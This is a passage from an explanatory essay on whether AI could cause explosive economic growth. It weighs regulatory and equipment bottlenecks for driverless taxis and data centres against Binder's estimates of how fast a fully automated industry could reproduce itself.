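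Competition between states and cities has helped Waymo expand. *Waymo's next five cities are all in red states*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how the company turned to Republican-led states with more favourable laws. Competition has had less effect where opposition is strong. The Washington bill failed even though its supporters warned that Maryland or Virginia would get ahead of the city. The question is open again in New York, where a Waymo-funded group is campaigning for a new law.

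### How hard is it to stop AI everywhere?

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even strict regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They accept that governments could limit the training of large AI systems, ban AI from certain work or restrict the data that companies may use. But enough governments would have to maintain such limits for decades to keep world growth at its historical rate. Any country that dropped them could gain enormous wealth and perhaps a military advantage.

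A single project may need many consents, which makes it easy to block. Blocking a technology everywhere is harder because many governments have to agree. Suppose a project needs ten consents and has a 90% chance of getting each one, while a worldwide ban depends on 50 governments that each have a 90% chance of keeping to it. If all these decisions are independent, the project gets all ten consents about 35% of the time, and the ban holds about 0.5% of the time.

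Driverless taxis partly confirm the first calculation, since one tied committee vote was enough to keep them out of Washington. But decisions are rarely independent. A good safety record in Phoenix makes approval in Denver more likely. If one city refuses, Waymo can also take its cars to another. A single refusal can do more harm to a company that needs a power line across a particular valley, because it can't build the line elsewhere.

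Erdil and Besiroglu support the second half of the argument with England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. Workers left anyway, smugglers took out machines and blueprints, and England eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because England was trying to keep machines from foreigners who wanted them, whereas a government worried about AI would mainly restrict its use at home.

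Nuclear power is a better example for the sceptics. The Gradient notes that nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Many countries slowed construction independently, without a worldwide ban, because they had similar worries about safety and cost. Worries about jobs or safety could slow AI in the same way.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite partly successful arms control. They argue that the incentives to have AI are similarly strong. This is persuasive for military AI and for research that a government considers vital to its security, but less so for courtrooms, hospitals and taxis, where a country can keep human workers without becoming much weaker than its rivals. If laws reserved even a few per cent of essential tasks for people, they would create the kind of permanent weak link that limits growth in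 Jones and Tonetti's model.

Enforcement may also become harder over time. In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed an estimate that the cost of training an AI system of a given quality falls about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and Besiroglu warned that stopping people from training one would take surveillance on an unprecedented scale. But explosive growth also requires enough computers to run millions of AI workers, and large data centres are hard to hide.

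### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy and Besiroglu debated an early version of this dispute months after the release of ChatGPT. Assuming AI could do most or all of the work people do, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability near the lower end of the explosive range.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI. An AI might have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice. Most American car makers have to sell through dealers. Lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. People might also insist on human judges or prefer human teachers. Clancy did not think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he expected that together they would. Industries that escaped them might improve explosively, but the Baumol effect would shrink their share of GDP.

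Besiroglu replied that the possible gains were large enough to make governments change their rules or companies find ways around them. Companies could also spend some of their new wealth on saving time, for example by launching ten rocket designs at once instead of one after another. He also warned that if AI made most human labour worthless, workers would lose political influence, and the people who profited from AI could write the rules. Clancy answered that this assumes AI has already become extremely powerful, which the bottlenecks might prevent. By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

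AI has advanced quickly since then, as Besiroglu expected, while its adoption by firms and cities looks more like what Clancy described. But both men were discussing AI that can do nearly everything, which does not exist yet. Washington's decision to turn down a safer taxi is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a technology that could multiply their citizens' incomes.

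## Electricity, permits and equipment for data centres

Data centres are a tougher test of the sceptics' argument than driverless taxis. A city that turns down driverless taxis gives up a convenience and disappoints one company, whereas some of the world's richest companies want data centres and believe their future depends on them. If construction is still slow, a lack of money or motive can't explain it.

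Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by October that plan had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

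Funding is limited. In their latest quarter, these four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI company to announce a spending cut within six months. But a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

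### From empty land to a working data centre

To open a data centre, a company needs permission to use the land, a supply of electricity, a building and a lot of specialised equipment. The table gives rough times for the main steps in the United States.

| Step | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and local permits | Months, or no limit if officials refuse | Consent |
| Federal environmental review, if required | Legal limit of one or two years | Consent |
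| Grid study | About two years in the largest region | Consent and calculation |
| Large transformer | About two and a half years | Factory capacity |
| Large gas turbine | About four years | Factory capacity |
| Construction up to first operation | Just over one year to 3.6 years | Physical work |

Many private data centres don't need a federal environmental review, which applies only to projects that use federal land, money or permits. The power lines that supply them may still need one. Full reviews took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and a 2023 law gives agencies two years to finish one.

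In a grid study, the operator simulates how the new customer would affect the network and works out which lines and substations it would have to add. PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the East Coast, has proposed a 12-month process that it says "should be twice as fast as the current process" (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). That implies the current process takes about two years. New power stations wait longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that those completed in 2023 had typically applied for a connection almost five years earlier.

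The construction times come from Epoch AI's satellite tracking, as described in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). After the roof is finished, workers typically need about 150 days to install and connect the computers.

The total time depends on how many steps a company can run in parallel. Suppose zoning takes nine months, the grid study two years, the transformer two and a half years and construction two years. One after another, these steps would take seven and a quarter years. If the company orders the transformer and starts building as soon as it has zoning approval, while the grid study is under way, it finishes in three and a quarter years. The transformer is then the last step to finish, so halving the construction time would save nothing. Ordering the transformer before the zoning decision would save another six months, but if zoning were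 refused, the company could be left with a transformer and no site for it. A rich company can afford to take that risk to finish sooner.

### Colossus 2

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs its progress from satellite images and company filings. IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers, excluding cooling.

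| Date | Stage | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| October 2025 | First group of computers running | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Second group running | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Further expansion complete | 946 MW |
| February 2027 | Third building complete (projected) | 1,531 MW |

xAI's site went from land clearing to its first computers in under eight months and to 946 MW in less than sixteen, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. It was built this quickly partly because xAI avoided some slow steps. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the company bought an existing warehouse of a million square feet rather than starting from an empty field. It also generated its own electricity with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Mississippi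 treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit.

Even this project took longer than some analysts expected. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the site might reach a gigawatt in about three months, but it took about nine months to get close.

Other large sites have also gone up quickly. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. This is good evidence about construction but weaker evidence about the whole process, because Epoch AI counts from when crews begin clearing land or building. It leaves out time spent earlier on zoning or waiting for a grid study, and its sample excludes projects that never got permission.

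The power capacity of the largest data-centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by 130% a year. AI infrastructure is therefore already growing far faster than the 30% a year that defines explosive growth, but investment in it made up only 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. If the trend continued for another five years, the largest site would use about 60 GW, two-thirds of Texas's record peak demand.

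### The queue in Texas

By August 2026, ERCOT, the non-profit that runs the main Texas grid, had received connection requests for more than 1,800 projects. The requests totalled more than 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). This was over five times the state's record demand of 91 GW, set in July.

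Companies will never build most of these projects. Developers often apply at several sites because they don't know which will get power first. Most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt as security to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt project that is $50 million, little more than 0.1% of what a gigawatt at Colossus 2 cost. The sum might deter a speculator with land and no customers, but not a large technology company.

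On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped allowing data centres of 75 MW or more to start operating. The order probably does not cover the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or sites that rely entirely on their own generators (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

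Only the pause on environmental permits has clearly ended. The state was issuing permits again by 16 November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Its reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them a week later.

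The audit has been of some use. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and another 158, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW. If planners treated all those requests as serious, they would design power lines that nobody needed, so removing the weak requests could speed up the rest. But the top tier alone equals almost three-quarters of the state's record demand, so Texas has a real shortage of grid capacity as well as an inflated queue.

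### Local opposition and federal reforms

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly elsewhere too. In July New York's governor signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). Since February, more than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused new projects for several months to a year, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. On 3 November voters in ten states backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. A common limit was 25 MW, about a fortieth of the size of Colossus 2.

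Opposition to data centres has not stopped the boom so far. American data centre capacity under construction grew 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects developers to move rejected projects to other towns. But most of the growth came before New York's moratorium, the Texas pause and the November votes. Bans mainly affect projects that haven't started, so their effect on construction would appear later.

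The federal government has tried to speed up permits and grid connections. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to exempt more large data centres from environmental review and to offer them federal land. The order helps with federal permits, but towns still control zoning. That October the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for connecting large users to the grid. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their own rules or propose better ones, which was less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

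Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the replies of all six grid operators. PJM's reply includes a faster study that would take a year, halving a wait of about two years. But PJM expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027, so no project is likely to finish the study before late 2028.

PJM's other proposals could help sooner. It wants to let data centres connect early if they can cut their electricity use within five minutes when the grid is short of power. A centre that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service altogether.

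A dispute in October shows a bottleneck that is almost entirely a matter of coordination. PJM expects a power shortage from 2027 and wanted large new users either to secure extra generation or to be the first to lose power in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Yet David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). He and PJM largely agreed about what should happen, but the states have to write the rules.

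### Shortages of equipment

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then safely supply buildings. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks, up from about a year in 2021. The wait for gas turbines is longer. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, had about 80 GW of orders and reservations and planned to make about 20 GW a year, so a new customer would wait about four years. Companies in a hurry use smaller turbines, which are easier to get but usually less efficient.

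Memory chips are scarce too. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data very quickly. By October 2025 SK Hynix, the leading producer, had sold everything it could make in 2026. New factories take years to build. Micron announced a large memory plant near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022, broke ground in January 2026 and expected to produce its first chips around 2030. Construction took more than three years to start partly because of environmental reviews, so permitting delays can contribute to equipment shortages.

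Manufacturers also have good reasons not to expand as fast as they could. Turbine makers built too much capacity in the boom around 2000 and suffered when orders collapsed. A new factory needs decades of sales, and if AI spending fell in 2028, its owner would be left with idle production lines. Long waits are therefore partly due to manufacturers' doubts about how long the AI boom will last. Larger deposits or guaranteed purchases from AI companies could persuade them to build more.

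Until they do, data centres mostly get more equipment by outbidding other buyers. Powell (2026) argues that the AI boom is already raising the cost of electricity, capital and skilled workers for the rest of American industry. His statistical evidence, a correlation of 0.94 between AI investment and industrial electricity prices, is weak because any two things that both rise over a few years tend to be correlated. The mechanism is sensible, though. If a data centre gets its transformer a year early because a chemical plant gets one a year late, the speed of the AI build-out exaggerates how fast the whole economy could expand.

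### How much is institutional? A comparison with China

China added about 277 GW of solar power in 2024, more than five times as much as the United States. China's electricity system is a little more than twice as large, so it added solar over twice as fast relative to the size of its system. Institutions don't explain all of the difference, because China also makes most of the world's solar panels and the United States taxes imported panels.

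Power lines allow a cleaner comparison between China and the United States. Between 2016 and 2019 China built a line of about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang to the east of the country that can carry 12 GW. SunZia, a line of about 890 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, can carry 3 GW. Its developers proposed it in 2006 but could not begin construction until 2023. Crews needed only two to three years to build it. About 85% of the time from proposal to completion went on permits, disputes over the route and financing. SunZia is an extreme case, partly because the military objected to a route near a missile range, but it shows that American crews can build quickly once they have permission.

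China can build power lines quickly partly because a state company owns most of the grid, individuals don't own land, and people who live along the route have few ways to object. Some of the delay in the United States comes from protecting people whom the Chinese system can ignore.

Waits for a grid connection also vary widely among rich democracies. The property consultancy JLL put the wait for a new 50 MW site at about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam, according to *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software company Archdesk. Developers everywhere buy transformers from many of the same manufacturers, so differences this large must come mostly from local grids and the rules for expanding them.

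China's advantage in electricity has not given it the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the United States will need 20 to 30 GW for AI by late 2027, and that 30 GW is about 5% of average American generating capacity but only 2.5% of China's. China could supply that much power easily, but it doesn't have enough chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW and should reach 351 MW in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The data centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

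One cause of China's chip shortage is a lack of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Another cause is that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

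### Which delays could better AI shorten?

Grid studies seem the easiest step for AI to speed up, because much of the work is simulation. PJM has worked with Google since 2025 on AI tools to process connection requests, but the promised halving of its study time comes from a change of procedure, which would replace three complete studies with a shorter screening stage and one full study. Better AI could run each simulation faster, but operators also have to repeat studies when projects drop out of the queue.

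In the worked example above, cutting the grid study from two years to one would not let the data centre open any sooner, because the transformer would still arrive after two and a half years. AI would first have to shorten the wait for equipment. It might design transformers that are easier to make or help existing factories produce more, and robots could eventually help build new factories. The pace would depend on how quickly an automated industry could expand.

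AI is least likely to help with winning local consent. It can write permit applications and design quieter buildings that use less water, and this may persuade some officials. But a campaigner in Ohio told Reuters that many residents don't want a data centre nearby even if it generates its own power, because they worry about their children's health. A company may do better by building elsewhere or offering the town money than by producing a more intelligent application.

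AI companies can also get more out of the data centres they already have. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain came from using less computing for the same work, Muse could do about ten times as much work in the same data centres, without new permits or transformers. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing, which shortages of power or capital may constrain. So far, companies have used efficiency gains to run more AI, and their spending on data centres has kept rising.

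## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

The factories that make transformers, turbines and chips need more machines, buildings and people to expand. In the long run the supply of people limits their growth, because a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone leaves many of the machines idle. If robots and AI could do all the work, industry could manufacture its own workers, and its growth would depend on how quickly it could copy its own equipment. Such an economy is a *self-reproducing industry*.

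Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, which held technology fixed, implied that such an economy could grow explosively without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. The case for fast industrial growth therefore doesn't depend on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

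### An economy with one good

Suppose an economy makes a single good and uses it as both material and equipment. Let *a* be the share of output that industry uses up as materials, *k* the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output, and δ (delta) the share of equipment that wears out each year.

1. From a yearly output of X, industry uses up aX as materials and has (1 − a)X left.
2. Producing X takes kX of equipment, of which δkX wears out each year.
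3. After replacing the worn-out equipment, industry can add (1 − a)X − δkX of new equipment.
4. Dividing this by the existing equipment, kX, gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

With a = 0.5, k = 2 and δ = 0.05, growth is 0.25 − 0.05, or 20% a year. Halving the equipment needed for the same output would raise growth to 45%. The formula doesn't include the number of workers.

The formula assumes that people consume nothing. If they consumed half of what remains after materials, growth in the example would fall from 20% to 7.5%. If they consumed four-fifths, roughly the share Americans consume today, growth would be zero, because the remaining fifth would all go to replacing worn-out equipment.

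### Many industries

A real economy has many industries that supply each other, and the ones that need the most equipment slow the growth of the rest. Suppose a factory needs one machine and half a unit of electricity for every machine it makes in a year, while power stations need four machines for every unit of electricity. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its factories and 200 in its power stations. If nothing wears out, it adds 100 machines to a stock of 300 and grows 33% a year. Growth would rise to 40% if factories needed half as much equipment, and to 50% if power stations did.

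The *von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which all industries can keep growing together if they reinvest everything. It is the g that solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. The tables A, D and B give, per unit of output, the materials each industry uses up, the equipment it wears out and the equipment it holds. With a single industry, the equation becomes 1 = a + δk + gk, which rearranges to the earlier formula. With many industries, solving it also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest.

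### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate from American data in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each industry buys from every other, and could use 398 of the 402 industries they cover. He added official figures for how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, and included public roads, water systems and power stations. The capital totalled about $34 trillion.

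Binder finds that if labour were free and plants kept their current hours, output would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year, rising 84% over a year and doubling in about 14 months. He then adds the cost of replacing workers, assuming that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, doing the work of about four people. If its labour is valued at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of a data centre, would do the thinking for about 130 workers.

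The table shows how long output takes to double as Binder adds each cost in turn. Emergency hours mean running plants around the clock with normal stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
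| Plus delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Even a doubling every 36 months means growth of about 26% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Robots and data centres would together account for only about 2%.

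Binder checked whether the United States is unusual by repeating the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed data. Doubling times range from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable. The check doesn't cover China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

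The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. In his results, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time at emergency hours from 11 months to 18, although he writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that even an increase of that size would not significantly affect growth. His computing costs also depend on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

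### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, assuming that full automation is already possible and that nobody's consumption falls. He measures progress by energy output because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months before new equipment starts working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

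The timing depends little on how much people invest at the start. In a simpler model by Binder, investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. Because growth compounds, halving the investment delays the outcome by only about one doubling time of the robot economy.

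Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier phase in which AI directs human workers. They suggest that more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Binder's data suggest that this estimate is too high unless firms also build much more equipment. Running every plant for every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment. In the third part of his series, he reports that the best tenth of plants produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

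### Raw materials

Faster growth would force mines to use poorer ore. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. The ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that if the economy grew fivefold, new ore would contain about 0.25% copper and mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne of metal; if it grew tenfold, the ore would contain 0.15% and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

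Metals would slow growth very little at first, because mining is only about 1% of output and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder calculates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that producing 30 times today's GDP with the resources now in use would take more of them than the world has. Both can be true, because thirtyfold growth takes about five doublings and Binder's estimates for copper stop being reliable after a little more than three. To keep growing beyond that point, an economy would have to make things from different materials.

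Energy is a more immediate problem. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would badly damage the climate. Binder finds that switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before any building delays. Four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through the night, so the actual doubling time would be longer. For an economy that gives up fossil fuels and keeps today's methods, a doubling time of about two years is therefore more realistic than one.

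### Could industry double in weeks?

Today's methods suit an economy with expensive workers and slow growth. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment now, but an economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Cheaper equipment that wore out sooner would let that economy grow faster. In the third part of his series, Binder combines such equipment with other changes, including removing offices and reviving older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. He estimates that output could then double every four to eight months.

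The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how far better technology could speed up energy production. The *energy payback time* is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that depends on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, or double more than about once a week. Binder puts the payback time of solar power at about 1.6 years with current technology.

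Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Large gains would therefore have to come from using less material. Binder designs a solar panel made of thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and has to last only a year. His system stores power for the night in batteries based on iron ore and sends electricity 1,000 kilometres. It would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, the system could double in 16 days. Across his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every transport step takes twelve days.

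The design depends on parts that nobody makes at scale. One battery catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Making the panels would exhaust current reserves of two ingredients, caesium and iodine, at about 100 terawatts, which is five to six times the world's present energy use. Iodine is also available from seawater.

Other industries would also stop the whole economy from doubling in weeks. Binder calculates that, with today's technology, free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then become the limit. He thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy production, because it needs longer supply chains and more advanced factories.

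Living things copy themselves much faster than factories. The fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that live on sunlight, double every couple of hours. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cites duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two, as evidence that solar panels need not take a year to generate the energy used to make them. Size explains part of the difference. An engineer who read Binder's series calculates that machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. Davidson and Hadshar expect that microscopic robots will eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

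These comparisons show that physics allows very fast copying, but algae have a much easier task than an industry does. They absorb sunlight and dissolved nutrients where they float, and they don't have to smelt steel or send power across a country. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures. Their fastest growth is also brief, because algae that doubled every two hours would multiply about 4,000-fold in a day and soon run out of light or nutrients.

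### Building delays, permits and chips

A delay reduces growth more when the economy grows fast, because the resources tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more factories. Suppose equipment makes twice its own value in new equipment each year, so that the continuous growth rate without delays would be 2 a year. If new equipment takes a year to start working, the growth rate g satisfies g = 2e^(−g), which gives about 0.85. Making equipment twice as productive would then raise the growth rate only to 1.2.

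In Binder's model, output at emergency hours still doubles in about 17 months even if buildings take about four years to construct. Builders buy materials gradually, so a four-year project ties up money for an average of roughly two years before the building is useful.

Permits are harder to fit into this calculation. If an economy doubled every year and permits took three years, firms would have to apply now for eight times as much construction as they start today. They could do this if officials approved applications reliably, but refusals, like those many data centres now face, would stop projects. A podcast summary from Forethought says Binder's roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. His results support that claim for delays but not for refusals. The faster estimates, with doubling times of four to eight months, assume that AI removes all regulatory delay and leave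 out order backlogs, such as today's long waits for transformers and turbines.

Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion without stopping it. His view is more convincing for factories than for taxis, since a factory can export its goods from a country that welcomes it. But other governments could refuse to sell that country chips and minerals, just as they could with a special AI zone.

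Some readers of the series expect chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips would be only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes. He adds that firms could make up for long waits by expanding production. But he admits that he hasn't studied the industry in detail and that a broader category in his data might hide a bottleneck.

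The most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Binder assumes an economy without trade, so he in effect treats these products as ones that typical American plants in the same industries could make. If learning to make them took a decade, that could delay the first few doublings, however little the products cost. This is a reason to doubt Binder's dates more than his eventual growth rate, though AI might shorten the learning and some robots may not need the most advanced chips.

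### Who would reinvest everything?

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy could grow with a given set of production methods if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything. It doesn't show when machines will be able to do all the work, or whether anyone will use them this way. Grilo (2026), commenting on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

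Binder goes further and argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. But growth could also stay slow after full automation if people consumed most of what machines make or refused permission to build. His calculation does answer the common objection that an economy can't grow this fast without new ideas. If some tasks always needed people, growth would eventually reach a limit, though Binder argues that with one task in 20 left to people, output could rise 20-fold before more workers were necessary.

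Most people want houses, holidays and medical care more than factories, but high returns would give them a strong reason to invest first. In a standard model of saving, the best growth rate is (λ − ρ)/η, where λ is the von Neumann rate, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is small, people reinvest about 1/η of their income. Binder cites estimates of η between 1 and 2, which imply reinvesting at least half.

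Those estimates come from ordinary economies, where investments don't normally double in a year, so they are an unreliable guide to what people would do in an economy where they did. Reinvesting half of output would not be far above what China has done, since it has invested more than 40% of its GDP for about two decades. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods available to consumers would double every 20 months.

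Growth also needs people who want the extra output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This leaves room for at least three doublings without anyone wanting new kinds of goods. But a poor family's wish for a better house leads to more construction only if the family or someone else can pay for it. If a few companies owned the robots and other people lost their wages, much of this need would never become demand. The owners might still reinvest, for profit or power.

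Competition could push countries to reinvest more of their output. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other produces about twice as much. A government that feared its rival's army might not accept that gap. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a race. They might, because they can more easily hold down consumption and override local objections. But military rivalry doesn't always speed up growth. A tank takes steel and machine time to build but produces nothing, so a country that uses its output to make weapons grows more slowly than one that makes machine tools.

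### American mobilisation in the Second World War

The United States came close to this kind of forced investment during the Second World War. According to official figures, its real GDP grew about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943, a total of about 64%. The government stopped production of civilian cars in February 1942 and decided which factories got steel, copper and aluminium. Household consumption was about the same in 1943 as in 1941, although total output had risen by more than a third.

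The war supports two of Binder's assumptions. The United States, a rich democracy, held consumption roughly constant for several years while output rose quickly, and it expanded the industries that make equipment much faster than the rest of the economy. Machine tool output rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942. American industry also ran much longer hours, as Binder assumes robot factories would.

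US growth during the Second World War stayed well below 30% a year and did not last. Much of it came from putting unemployed people to work, and few were left by 1943, when unemployment had fallen to about 2%. Robots would remove that limit. But the government spent most of the extra output on weapons and soldiers rather than on equipment that could make more equipment, and private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943. Wartime growth therefore doesn't show how fast an economy can grow when it reinvests nearly everything. It is better evidence about when the public will consent to a rapid buildup. Americans accepted rationing and government control of industry after an attack on their country, and most of those controls ended soon after the war did.

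## What growth to the scale of a Dyson sphere requires

Within about 13 to 26 years, an industry that kept doubling every year or two would need more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. To keep growing, it would have to move into space. The most ambitious version of this idea is the *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. People often call it a Dyson sphere.

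### Dyson's proposal

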